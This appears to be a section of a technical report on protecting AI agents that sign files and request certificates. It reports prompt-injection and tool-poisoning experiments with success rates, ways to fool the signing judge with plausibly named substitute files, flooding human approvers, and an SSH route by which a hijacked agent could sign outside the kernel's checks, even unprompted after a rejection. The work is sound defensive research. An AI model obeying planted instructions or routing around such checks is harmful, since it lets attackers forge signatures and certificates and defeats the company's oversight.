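Sambrook and Sovio planted instructions in the files and emails that the agent read, using an attack template from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of injection attacks. They combined three signing tasks with four attacker goals: getting a signature on either of two other files (one goal for each file), getting a file signed before the main task, and reading out the private key. They ran each of the 12 combinations four times on each of three open models, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, making 144 trials with the five layers and 144 without.

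| Attacker's goal | System without the layers | Successes without the layers | Successes with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different file | HSM only | 16 of 72 (22.2%) | 0 of 72 |
| Sign a file before the main task | HSM only | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Read out the private key | Key in an ordinary file | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 0 of 36 |
| All goals | Both | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 |

Sambrook and Sovio used two comparison systems, one for the signing goals and one for key theft. For the signing goals, they kept the same HSM but turned off the other layers, and attackers got 18 unwanted signatures in 108 trials without ever obtaining the key. For key theft, they gave the comparison agent access to a folder containing the private key. With an HSM there is no such file to read, so these attacks failed against the full system whatever the model did. The hardware therefore prevented theft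 of the key but not its misuse, which stopped only when the kernel compared hashes. The overall figure of 18.1% averages results from both comparison systems, so it is not the attack rate of either one.

The system prompt told the models to follow all instructions without refusing. This is a sensible way to test the layers, since they go untested when a model refuses the injection, but it probably made the models follow injections more often than they would in normal use. A fourth model, MiniMax-M27, followed only one injection in 48 even with this prompt, and Sambrook and Sovio left it out. Including it would lower the overall rate without the layers to 14.1%.

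The models also failed in different ways, so an operator could not have predicted one model's behaviour from another's results. Qwen signed the wrong file in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed the key. DeepSeek signed the wrong file once in 24 trials and revealed the key in 6 of 12. The attack success rate for gpt-oss-120b also differed between hosting services, at 14.6% in the main test and 21.7% in an earlier run with another provider.

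Sambrook and Sovio calculate that the true success rate against the five layers could be as high as 2.6%. With no successes in *n* trials, the upper end of their 95% interval is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96,

which for *n* = 144 gives 3.84/147.84. This treats the trials as independent, but they were 36 combinations of model and scenario, each repeated four times at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same every time. With *n* = 36, the limit would be 9.6%. However, neither figure matters much for the file substitutions, because a file with the wrong hash will fail the comparison however many times the agent submits it. The trials mainly test whether the program applies the rule correctly.

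A separate test attacked the session layer directly, without a language model. The attacks reused an old key exchange, altered one byte of a token, tried to replace the stored prompt, and asked for more signatures than the quota allowed. Each failed in all 20 attempts.

Sambrook and Sovio also gave the agents four legitimate tasks. The models completed all 20 they attempted, but only ten of these ran with the layers on. Gpt-oss-120b did not attempt two of the tasks in either condition. By the same formula, ten successes in ten tasks are compatible with a system that blocks up to 28% of legitimate work. In a further check with ten legitimate requests for each model, the judge also blocked none.

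The main test ran on SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM but lacks its physical protection. The team checked that the kernel also worked with a real TPM chip, but did not repeat the injection tests on it. The hash comparison happens before the request reaches the device, so the choice of device should not affect the injection results. The study did not include any of the leading closed models. All its model calls cost less than $4, so other researchers could cheaply repeat it with those models.

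### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker can also reach the agent through its list of tools. In *tool poisoning*, the attacker runs an MCP server that the agent is connected to and hides an instruction in the description of one of the server's tools. The agent loads every description at the start of a session. When the user later asks for something related, the hidden instruction leads the model to misuse a different, legitimate tool. The poisoned tool never has to run, so monitoring its behaviour would not reveal the attack.

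*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works, using 1,348 attack cases built on 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. The models explicitly refused in less than 3% of cases. Attacks that changed one detail of a requested action, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often (46.7%). The two types that triggered a separate action succeeded 26.7% and 36.7% of the time. This is a concern for signing, because swapping the file also changes only one detail of a requested action.

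Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones resist attacks far better. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026, using 11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain API. The attack success rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.4% for GPT-5.5, but 38.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent actually sent the harmful call, whereas Wang and colleagues recorded the calls that models proposed.

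The frameworks contributed little to this resistance. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of them deliberately checks tool descriptions. A simple scanner for suspicious phrases would have rejected only 20 of the 45 scenarios, and would have flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

Sambrook and Sovio first tried the MCPTox attacks unchanged, in their original setting of files, web pages and email. Between 36.7% and 48.3% succeeded, depending on the model. When they rewrote the attacks to target signing tools, only 3.1% to 9.4% succeeded. They then wrote three attacks of their own that redirect a signature to another file. Without the layers, these succeeded in all nine trials with gpt-oss-120b, eight of nine with DeepSeek and none of nine with Qwen.

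No attack succeeded when a hash was registered. The hash comparison is the same whether the agent got its bad instruction from an email or a tool description, so it covers both. The description scanner does not examine emails.

### How far the judge can be trusted

Sambrook and Sovio then turned layers off to find out which ones provided the protection. The table shows the attack success rate without and with the protection named in each row. The first row is based on nine trials per model and condition, and the others on 30.

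| Situation | Protection | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash registered | Hash comparison | 100% → 0% | 88.9% → 0% |
| No hash, engineer names no file | Escalation to a person | 86.7% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Engineer names a file, substitute has an unrelated name | Judge alone | 90.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 0% |
| Engineer names a file, substitute has a plausible name | Judge alone | 76.7% → 80.0% | 73.3% → 66.7% |
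| Engineer names no file | Judge alone | 63.3% → 66.7% | not reported |

When the substitute's name contained the word "leak", the judge stopped the attack in all 60 trials. Its instructions were to block names with such words, so a simple word list could have done the same. Sambrook and Sovio therefore gave the substitute a neutral name unrelated to the requested contract, and the judge again stopped all 60 attempts, this time because the names did not match. When they used a name that looked like a later, approved version of the contract, the judge blocked none of the 60 attempts, and attacks succeeded about as often as without it.

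The attacker names the substitute file, so the judge catches the substitution only if the attacker chooses the name badly. The judge never reads the files, so it cannot tell a legitimately revised contract from a forged one with the same name. When the engineer names no file, the judge has no name to compare with the substitute's.

In the trials that relied on escalation for protection, the judge approved all 264 signing calls that reached it, so a person had to deal with every attack that got that far. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the system's security never depends on the judge. They keep the judge because it can block a clumsy attack before anyone receives an approval request.

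That benefit seems small. The judge works only when the engineer has named a specific file. If that file already exists, the operator can usually register its hash, which also stops substitutes with plausible names. The judge would still be useful for a named file whose contents aren't final, such as a report that the agent will finish before signing.

This result comes from one small model that was given very little evidence, and other judges have done better. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier that reviews the actions of Anthropic's coding agent. The classifier's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because Anthropic gave it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. A signing judge might improve too if it received the differences between the file and the last approved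 version. But the design withholds the file's text because it could contain instructions aimed at the judge.

### Escalation without a human decision

The unwritten fix depends entirely on the person who receives the request, and the tests had no such person. When the kernel escalated an attack, nobody answered, so the request timed out and the kernel blocked it. In the legitimate tasks, the test software approved escalated requests automatically. The results therefore show that the kernel escalates requests when it should, but they assume an approver who always decides correctly.

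A human approver might often give the wrong answer. In August, Anthropic reported on a test in which 1,053 paid testers were asked to approve commands during a coding session. Anthropic had replaced one command with an obviously dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If approvers caught 13.6% of the unwanted signatures in Sambrook and Sovio's test without a hash, the attack success rate would be about 75% for gpt-oss-120b and 86% for DeepSeek, instead of zero. This estimate is pessimistic because the testers were not working on their own projects, and a release manager who approves two signatures a week would probably be more attentive. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic alternative that blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

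An approver also needs accurate information, but in many systems the agent writes the description of the action it wants approved, so a hijacked agent can leave out the harmful part. Kodathala and colleagues used 15 current language models as approvers to compare such descriptions with cards that trusted software generates from the actual call. In one case, the agent tried to send a report to the user's boss, as requested, with a hidden copy to an attacker. All 15 models approved the action when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown the card. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% with the agent's descriptions and 98% with the cards. With the cards, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The team did not test human approvers, so it is unknown how much the cards would help people.

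Agenra limits each approval to one exact call, but other systems often do not. Kodathala and colleagues examined existing agent software and found that in four of the eight cases they could measure, something could still change the action after a person had approved it. In their own design, the approver's phone signs a hash of the complete call, and a separate gateway runs only the call it has stored. This is a commitment check with different timing, because the person approves the hash after the agent proposes the call.

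The card would have to show the source code change when the request is to sign an unwritten fix. With only a file name and a hash, the person would have no more evidence than the judge had. The number of requests also needs a limit, which Sambrook and Sovio's prototype lacks. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that flooded a modelled human approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even against their own design.

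### Speed and load

Without the judge, a signature took about 10 milliseconds with the software HSM and 350 milliseconds with the TPM chip, which spent most of that time on the signing itself. Adding the judge raised these times to about 1.1 and 1.4 seconds. A delay of about a second matters little for a software release, but a service that signs thousands of login tokens an hour could not use the judge. Sambrook and Sovio intend the system for rare, valuable signatures.

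Delays grow when several agents sign at once. The table gives the average time per signature in a separate load test. Its single-agent figures differ somewhat from those above.

| Agents signing at once | Software HSM | Software HSM and judge | TPM chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 0.6 s | 1.3 s |
| 5 | 0.06 s | 6.1 s | 6.0 s |
| 10 | 0.08 s | 11.9 s | 10.9 s |
| 20 | 0.17 s | 23.6 s | 31.1 s |

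The software HSM performed well, levelling off at about 19 signatures per second. The judge handled fewer than one request per second however many agents were waiting, because a single copy of the model ran on one inexpensive graphics card and processed requests one at a time. With 20 agents and 0.76 requests per second, each agent would be expected to wait up to 20/0.76, or about 26 seconds, which is close to the measured average. More graphics cards would shorten the wait.

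The TPM is harder to fix, since a computer normally has only one. With ten agents there was one failure, a timeout while the chip was generating a key. With 20 agents, 67 of 100 signing calls failed, and in every case the kernel reported an expired token or an exhausted quota. Signatures took up to 179 seconds, so two slow ones in a row could outlast a five-minute session. The agents were legitimate and the chip was only slow, but the failures appeared in the session layer as refusals of authority, so an operator reading the log might mistake them for an attack.

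The kernel failed safely, because it refused signatures instead of skipping checks. But an attacker who could make many agents request signatures at once might be able to delay an urgent security release. Sambrook and Sovio suggest longer sessions or fewer agents per chip as a stopgap. Longer sessions would reduce the failures, but would also give anyone who hijacked a session more time to use it. Renewing a session while a request is waiting would address the cause, but the system has no way to do this.

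### Another way to the same key

The five layers protect only requests that go through the kernel. Developers also sign Git commits with SSH, the standard program for secure connections between computers, which can use a hardware key through PKCS#11. Sambrook and Sovio give the few lines of configuration needed. The key stays in the hardware, but SSH connects to the device directly and so skips the identity check, the session, the registered hash and the judge.

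Suppose the company sets up its release key this way for its engineers and gives the agent access to the same key through the kernel. If the agent can run ordinary commands on a machine configured this way, it can sign a commit by running Git, without having to defeat the kernel. A planted instruction could lead it to do so, and it might even do so unprompted after the kernel rejected a request.

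This risk arises because standard tools work with the hardware without modification, which Sambrook and Sovio present as an advantage. They warn that the kernel and the ordinary tools must never share a key. The agent should have its own key, or at least a separate section of the device with a different PIN, and the SSH configuration should not be on any machine that the agent can reach. In the main test, the agent had only the kernel's six tools and could not run commands, so the result of 0 of 144 does not cover this bypass.

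If the device keeps its own count of signatures, the company can detect such a bypass by comparing that count with the kernel's log. It can also compare the count with the number of published releases.

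## Certificate issuance and the limits of each check

Sambrook and Sovio's kernel protects a signature by comparing a file with a hash that the operator registered. Certificates can be checked in another way, because a certificate is a claim about the outside world, namely that the holder of a certain private key also runs a certain host. A CA can test this claim by contacting the host or by checking the *domain name system* (DNS), the internet's public directory of host names, and the result does not depend on how persuasive a ticket was.

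Public CAs, whose certificates browsers accept, must run such a test. They follow the *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and software companies. These rules are binding because browser makers enforce them. A company's internal CA is exempt and sets its own rules.

| Step | Public CA | Internal CA |
|---|---|---|
| Key generation | The server's owner generates the key pair, and the CA rejects known weak keys | The CA may generate the key pair itself |
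| Certificate request | The applicant confirms that the details are correct | Any form the company chooses |
| Proof of control | Required for every name | Only if the company adds it |
| Profile check | Software tests each draft certificate before signing | Optional |
| Signing | Certified HSM, and multi-factor login for every account that can cause issuance | An HSM or an ordinary file |
| Logging | Public logs, which many browsers require | Usually only the company's own log |
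| Installation and renewal | Lifetime of at most 200 days at present | Any lifetime |
| Revocation | Within 24 hours or five days, depending on the reason | The company's own deadline |

The profile check, or *linting*, finds errors of form, such as a missing field or a lifetime of 300 days, but does not test whether the names are correct.

A public CA may not issue a certificate for a bare internal name like build-07, because nobody can prove control of a name outside the public DNS. To use a public CA, the company in the running example would have to give the server a full public name. Suppose it owns example.com and calls the server build-07.example.com.

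### How a CA tests control

Most automated tests use ACME, a protocol for obtaining certificates without human help. The company's ACME client opens an account with the CA, identified by a key pair, and asks for a certificate for certain names. For each name, the CA returns a random token *t*. In the web version of the test, the client then places a file on the named host containing

*t* ‖ "." ‖ H(account's public key),

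and the CA fetches the file. In the DNS version, the client publishes a hash of the same string in the domain's DNS records. The string includes the account's key so that the answer works only for the account that asked.

An attacker who diverts internet traffic near the CA could answer its test in the host's place. The CA/Browser Forum therefore requires the CA to repeat the test from other places, at least 500 kilometres apart. Since June 2026 a CA has needed at least four such places, and it will need five from December. With four, no more than one may fail to confirm the result, so the attacker would have to answer the tests from the CA's main location and at least three of the others.

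A domain owner can also publish a *CAA record* in the DNS, which lists the CAs that may issue certificates for the domain. A public CA must check each name for this record and refuse to issue the certificate if the record excludes that CA.

### One extra name, five checks

Suppose the agent asks a public CA for a certificate for build-07.example.com and adds one more name. A planted ticket might have asked it to add cdn.example.net, the outsider's own machine, or test-04.example.com, the old test machine that the outsider has broken into. Or, with no attack, the agent might have copied shop.example.org from an old configuration file. The company sold that site last year, but its inventory still lists it under the engineer's name.

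| Check | What it receives | cdn.example.net | test-04.example.com | shop.example.org |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The ticket's text | May flag it | May flag it | Nothing to flag |
| Output filter | Two valid host names | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Issuance policy | The names and the inventory | Refuses | Permits | Permits |
| Proof of control | An answer from each name | Refuses, unless the outsider helps | Passes | Refuses |
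| CA's HSM | Data to sign and a key handle | Signs | Signs | Signs |

Only the proof of control prevents the certificate for shop.example.org from being issued. The policy check relies on the company's inventory, which is out of date, while the CA tests the site as it is today. The company's client can no longer put a file on that site or change its DNS records, so it cannot pass the CA's test. This test is worth having even when the policy rules are good, because it uses evidence from outside the company and fails for different reasons.

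Proof of control is a weaker check against cdn.example.net than it first appears. The company's client cannot place a file on the outsider's machine, but the outsider could make the machine give the expected answer. The CA would then have correct proof for both names, and the company would be in danger if an administrator later copied the private key to both machines. Proof of control protects the owner of a name from strangers who want a certificate for it, but not a company that has been tricked into sharing a certificate with a stranger, so the issuance policy is still necessary.

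It also doesn't help with test-04, which does belong to the company. The better remedy is to stop sharing keys. If every server generates its own key and requests a certificate for its own name, an outsider who breaks into test-04 gets nothing that works for build-07. Limiting each certificate to one name would be a nuisance for people who request certificates by hand, but much less of one where software makes the requests.

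### When an attacker can pass the test

The outsider could also ask a public CA directly for a certificate that covers build-07.example.com and uses the outsider's own key. The CA would refuse unless the outsider could pass the test. But if the company's agent can edit DNS records, a ticket asking it to add a "verification record" for some online service might be enough to pass it. Companies often add such records, so the ticket would look routine to a classifier.

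This would be worse than an added host name, because the outsider would have the private key from the start and the agent's log would contain no certificate request, only a small DNS change.

Since November 2025 the CA/Browser Forum has also allowed a form of DNS proof in which a record names an account at a CA and doesn't expire unless the owner sets an expiry date. The CA must check the record again if it last did so more than ten days ago. But a record that names the outsider's account would keep working until somebody noticed and removed it.

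Ordinary DNS proof has a wide scope too. Once a CA has confirmed control of example.com through the DNS, it may issue certificates for example.com and any name under it, and it may rely on that proof for up to 200 days. If an agent adds test-04 during that time, this doesn't trigger a new test. If the company had sold shop.example.org last month, the CA might also have issued a certificate for that name based on an old proof. A web test, by contrast, covers only the host that answered it.

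Until March 2028, a CA may also verify control of a domain by emailing a code to an address such as admin@ or webmaster@ at that domain and accepting a reply that contains the code. The Forum has advised against this method since March 2026. An agent that answers routine mail in such an inbox might confirm a stranger's certificate request.

A CAA record can limit the damage by naming the company's own account at its chosen CA, so that a proof from any other account is useless. Public CAs are only encouraged to honour this restriction today, but must do so from 15 March 2027. Anyone who can edit all the company's DNS records can also change the CAA record. The company should therefore give the agent no DNS rights and let its ACME client change only the records used for the tests.

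An internal CA that doesn't require proof of control relies only on its own issuance rules. If those rules accept any request from an approved client, the CA will sign a certificate for cdn.example.net as well as one for build-07. The company can have its internal CA run ACME tests. It can also put *name constraints* in the CA's own certificate to limit it to names under example.com. Software that checks the constraints will then reject a certificate for cdn.example.net even if the CA has signed it.

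### Requesting, approving and administering

The agent described so far only requests certificates. To get one from a public CA, a hijacked agent would still have to pass the CA's test, but the test offers little protection if the agent also controls the DNS. Sambrook and Sovio's experiments covered files, emails and Git commits, so they do not show how often a model would add the outsider's host name to a certificate request.

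A company might also use an agent to approve certificate requests from its own staff. The requester writes both the request and the reason the agent reads, so if an internal CA relies on this approval alone, an attacker needs only a persuasive reason to get a certificate. Public CAs limit the damage. A public CA may let a company check its own staff's requests, but it must itself confirm that the names belong to domains the company has proved it controls, and it may not delegate the proof of control. A fooled approver could then let through a bad certificate for test-04.example.com, but not for another company's domain.

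The riskiest job for an agent would be administering the CA's rules, such as which accounts may request which names. As with a key's policy, a planted ticket could lead the agent to allow an attacker's service to request certificates, and every false certificate would then comply with the rules. The agent would have made only one mistaken edit, possibly weeks before the first false certificate was issued.

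A public *root CA*, whose certificate comes with the browser, may sign only when an authorised person deliberately gives a direct command, which rules out automated signing. It signs rarely, mostly to create *subordinate CAs*, which issue everyday certificates automatically. A company could require the same kind of command for changes to its internal CA's policy, since those should also be rare.

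### Valid signatures on false certificates at DigiNotar

Two well-documented failures show what happens when these checks break down. Neither involved a language model.

In 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA), to produce hundreds of false certificates with valid signatures, although DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module (HSM). *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the official investigation for the Dutch interior ministry, found that the break-in began on web servers on 17 June. The CA servers had no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder reached them on 1 July by tunnelling through other machines. The intruder first tried to create certificates a day later and first succeeded on 10 July.

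The intruder had full administrative rights on all eight of DigiNotar's CA servers, and so could have the HSM sign certificates without copying a key, just as DigiNotar's own staff could. Staff activated keys in the HSM with smartcards, and an active key would sign whatever the CA software sent it. The company had almost no records of when anyone had used the cards, but the investigators found that several servers had been automatically producing signed lists of revoked certificates, which required active keys.

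One smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the break-in, and the log of the server that depended on it showed no activity in that period. If the card was in the vault and the key was inactive, the intruder could not have used that server to issue certificates. This is the strongest argument for requiring a person to activate an important key and for switching the key off afterwards.

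Checks on applicants did not help, because the intruder sent commands to the CA software from inside. An attacker who took over an agent that administers a CA would be in much the same position.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not determine from DigiNotar's logs how much damage the intruder had done, because the company stored the logs on the compromised servers and somebody had tampered with them. They identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The serial number of one false certificate for Google's sites survived only in a deleted database that they recovered.

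Revocation also failed because a CA revokes a certificate by publishing its serial number, and DigiNotar's logs recorded only the name on each certificate. Investigators found no serial number for 198 of the 531 certificates (37%). DigiNotar eventually changed its online status service to return "good" only for certificates that DigiNotar knew to be genuine. The CA/Browser Forum now forbids public CAs' status services from returning "good" for a serial number that the CA has never assigned.

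DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem. On 28 August somebody published a false certificate for Google, which attackers had been using for weeks to intercept internet traffic. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The company went bankrupt, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised it in *Operation Black Tulip* for not reporting the attack immediately.

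### Eighteen months in a public log

Outsiders could not find DigiNotar's false certificates until they met one in use. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts how the attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can search for certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate without signed proof that its CA submitted it to at least two logs. The owner of a name can find false certificates for it by searching the logs, but the logs do not prevent a CA from issuing them.

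Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs some of these logs, did not check them carefully enough for certificates covering its own address, 1.1.1.1. Millions of devices use that address to look up host names. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for it without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its system. Most of the host names on the certificates did not belong to any registered domain, so Fina cannot have properly tested control over them.

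| What happened to the certificates | Number | Time from issue to revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Fina revoked them almost at once | 5 | 1 to 33 minutes |
| Fina revoked them later, before any public report | 4 | 19 to 42 days |
| Still valid when the public reports began | 3 | 9 to 102 days |

The first public report that Cloudflare lists appeared on 1 September 2025, 561 days after Fina issued the first certificate. Cloudflare doesn't say when the certificates were logged, but a CA normally logs a certificate at about the time it issues it, so the evidence had probably been public for about 18 months. Fina had revoked nine certificates in that time, so someone there had dealt with them, but it kept issuing new ones.

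Cloudflare runs a service that warns customers about this kind of mistake, but admits to three failures in its own use of the service. The software did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare had too many names and too little filtering for people to review every alert. Because the alerts were so noisy, the company had also not turned them on for all its domains.

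Two people then reported the certificates through Cloudflare's programme for security flaws, and staff misjudged both reports. The company did not react until 3 September, when it responded to a message on Mozilla's public mailing list. CyberInsider credits the message to Youfu Zhang, a security researcher. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, told Cloudflare that evening that it was blocking the certificates. Fina had revoked the last of them within 20 hours of the message.

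Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a private key, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Apple, Mozilla and Google's Chrome and Android did not trust Fina by default. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. The discovery depended partly on luck, because Fina could have left the certificates out of public logs. Most software that uses the 1.1.1.1 service does not require certificates to be logged and would still have accepted them.

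The company in the running example could avoid Cloudflare's problem with noise by having software compare each new log entry for example.com with the company's list of requested certificates. A person would then need to review only the entries that match nothing on the list. This would reveal a certificate that an outsider had obtained with a planted DNS record, but not the certificate for build-07 and test-04, because the company's own agent requested it. An internal CA's certificates would not appear in the public logs.

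### Shorter lifetimes

A false certificate remains usable until it expires unless someone notices and revokes it. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to make certificates expire much sooner. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstaining. All four software makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it.

The last column of the table is a calculation for a company that has 500 public certificates and replaces each one after two-thirds of its maximum lifetime, leaving time to fix any problems.

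| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of a proof of control | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | about 690 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | about 1,370 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | about 2,740 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | about 5,820 |

Certificates issued before each date keep working until they expire, as Stanford University IT has told its users. DigiCert, a large public CA, sets its maximum certificate lifetime one day below each limit and moved to 199 days in February 2026. The limits do not apply to internal CAs.

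The ballot's main argument is that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue. The older it gets, the more likely it is that the domain has changed hands or somebody else has obtained its private key. Revocation is supposed to deal with such cases, but the CA/Browser Forum considers it unreliable. Unlike expiry, which is automatic, revocation requires several parties to act in time, and a browser that checks a certificate's status may get no response.

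The two cases suggest that a 47-day limit helps, but only to a limited extent. The intruder made the first false certificates for Google on 10 July 2011. Under a 47-day limit, they would have expired on 26 August, only two days before the public learned of the attack. The limit would have cut the total time that Fina's 12 certificates were valid before revocation from about 276 days to about 219, or by a fifth. It is more useful against certificates that nobody finds.

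The cuts effectively force companies to automate. If a renewal takes ten minutes by hand, going from 690 renewals a year to 5,820 raises the work from about 115 hours to 970, or roughly half of one person's working time. If staff forget one renewal in 500, the company goes from one or two expired certificates a year to about 12. From 2029 it will also need a new proof of control for nearly every renewal, because the previous one will be more than ten days old. The Forum adds that companies should have automated anyway. Its rules have always required CAs to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, so a website's owner should be able to replace one in a day.

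TWCA, a Taiwanese CA, abstained. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes it as calling the final step "too drastic". TWCA feared that some sites would fail to automate and might go back to unencrypted connections.

Cutting certificate lifetimes from 398 days to 47 also puts about eight times as many entries into the public logs for the same number of websites. Cloudflare's staff could not keep up with the alerts at the old rate, so using software to match entries will become more important.

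### An ACME client or an agent

An ordinary ACME client is probably better than an agent at handling all these renewals. The client reads a fixed list of names from a configuration file, answers the CA's tests, installs the new certificate and repeats this on schedule. None of these steps requires judgement. The client also never reads tickets, so nobody can use one to hijack it.

Even a very reliable agent would make more mistakes than the client. If it handled 99.9% of renewals correctly, it would still get about six of the 5,820 wrong each year, perhaps in six different ways. A client can also fail, for example after a firewall change, but it usually fails in the same way each time, and a simple alarm can flag any certificate close to expiry. The client's account key and DNS rights are valuable to an attacker, so the company should run the client on a machine the agent cannot reach.

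A client will also renew the certificate for a name that shouldn't be on its list. If test-04 is listed by mistake, it will have a valid certificate until somebody removes the name. The company therefore needs to take care when it changes the list, which happens when it adds or retires a server, rather than at each renewal.

An agent could help with that decision without having the power to make it. It could read the ticket about the new build server and propose a change to the list, and an engineer could review the change before the client acts on it. If a planted message had added test-04, the engineer would see two new names in the change, although the ticket was about one server. The company might have a few dozen changes a year to review, instead of thousands of certificate requests, so its engineers could reasonably read each one. The approved list then works like a registered hash,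 because the client requests certificates only for names that someone has already approved.

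## How the layers combine and where they fail together

No single control covers all the ways the running example can go wrong. The table shows how each of five layers handles nine failures. "Prevents" means the layer stops the failure whenever the stated condition holds, and "reduces" means it stops only some cases. "Detects later" means the layer leaves a record for somebody to check, and "cannot detect" means it lacks the information to do so. In the table, policy code includes registered hashes and approved lists.

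| Failure | Input classifier | Output filter or exchange classifier | Policy code | Vault or HSM | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden request | Reduces: flags most known wordings | Reduces: judges the answer beside the request | Cannot detect: the answer needs no tool call | Cannot detect: no key involved | Cannot detect: software unchanged |
| Injected instruction | Reduces: flags typical planted text | Reduces: may flag an action nobody requested | Reduces: limits the resulting actions | Cannot detect: receives only the final request | Cannot detect: software unchanged |
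| Secret in output | Cannot detect: runs before the answer exists | Reduces: finds secrets with a known form | Reduces: limits what the agent can read | Prevents, for keys it never releases | Cannot detect: does not cover output |
| Permitted tool misused | Reduces, if planted text caused it | Reduces: compares the call with the request | Reduces: limits arguments and number of calls | Detects later: can log each use of a key | Cannot detect: the tool is genuine |
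| Key theft | Reduces: may flag text asking for the key | Reduces: recognises standard key formats | Reduces: can deny access to key files | Prevents, if the key cannot leave the device | Reduces: releases secrets only to approved software |
| Wrong file signed | Reduces: may flag planted text | Reduces: catches badly named substitutes | Prevents, if the right hash is registered | Detects later, if the log includes the hash | Cannot detect: the signing service is genuine |
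| False certificate name | Reduces: may flag planted text | Reduces: may flag an unexplained name | Prevents, if the approved list is correct | Cannot detect: signs what the CA sends | Cannot detect: does not cover names |
| Altered software | Cannot detect: reads only text | Cannot detect: reads only text | Cannot detect: may itself be altered | Cannot detect: accepts any program with the PIN | Prevents the altered build from getting the PIN |
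| Harmful administrative command | Reduces: may flag planted text | Reduces: compares the command with the request | Prevents, if the agent has no administrative tools | Reduces: can require a second administrator | Cannot detect: does not cover commands |

No layer in the table prevents an injected instruction from taking over the model, so the company must rely mostly on limiting what a hijacked agent can do. Many rows contain several layers that only reduce a failure. How well these layers work together depends on whether they miss the same attacks.

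### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose that three layers miss 10%, 20% and 5% of attacks, and that an attack succeeds only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, the combined miss rate is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes layering as based on the claim that the probability of all the layers failing together is the product of their individual failure probabilities. It adds that this product needs correcting where the layers do not fail independently.

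The correction can be large. Suppose that 2% of attacks get past all three layers for one shared reason, such as a language that none of the classifiers learned in training, while each layer's own miss rate stays the same. The layers then miss a further 8%, 18% and 3% of attacks separately. If those misses are independent among the remaining attacks, the combined rate is

0.02 + (0.08 × 0.18 × 0.03) / 0.98² ≈ 0.0204.

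The combined miss rate is about 2%, twenty times the earlier figure. Improving a single layer hardly changes it. If the company halved the 20% miss rate without fixing the shared weakness, the combined rate would fall only to 2.02%.

At most 5% of attacks can get past all the layers, because the best layer stops the other 95% by itself. The rate could be below 0.1% if each layer happens to catch what the others miss.

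Even a 0.1% chance of success per attempt matters if an attacker can keep trying. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If each attempt has a 2% chance, about 50 attempts give the same result. An attacker who finds a weakness the layers share may not need many more attempts, because the same attack will probably work again.

False alarms combine differently, because any one layer can block a harmless request. With false positive rates of 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2%, the combined rate is

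1 − 0.9995 × 0.999 × 0.998 ≈ 0.35%

if the false alarms are independent. If the layers always flag the same harmless requests, it is only 0.2%, so overlap is helpful for false alarms but harmful for misses. An agent's tasks suffer more than single questions do. If all three layers check each of 30 steps in a task, about 10% of harmless tasks will run into at least one false alarm.

### How much real layers overlap

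For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact probability that both miss the same input:

*P*(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, and can reach 1 only if both layers miss exactly the same inputs.

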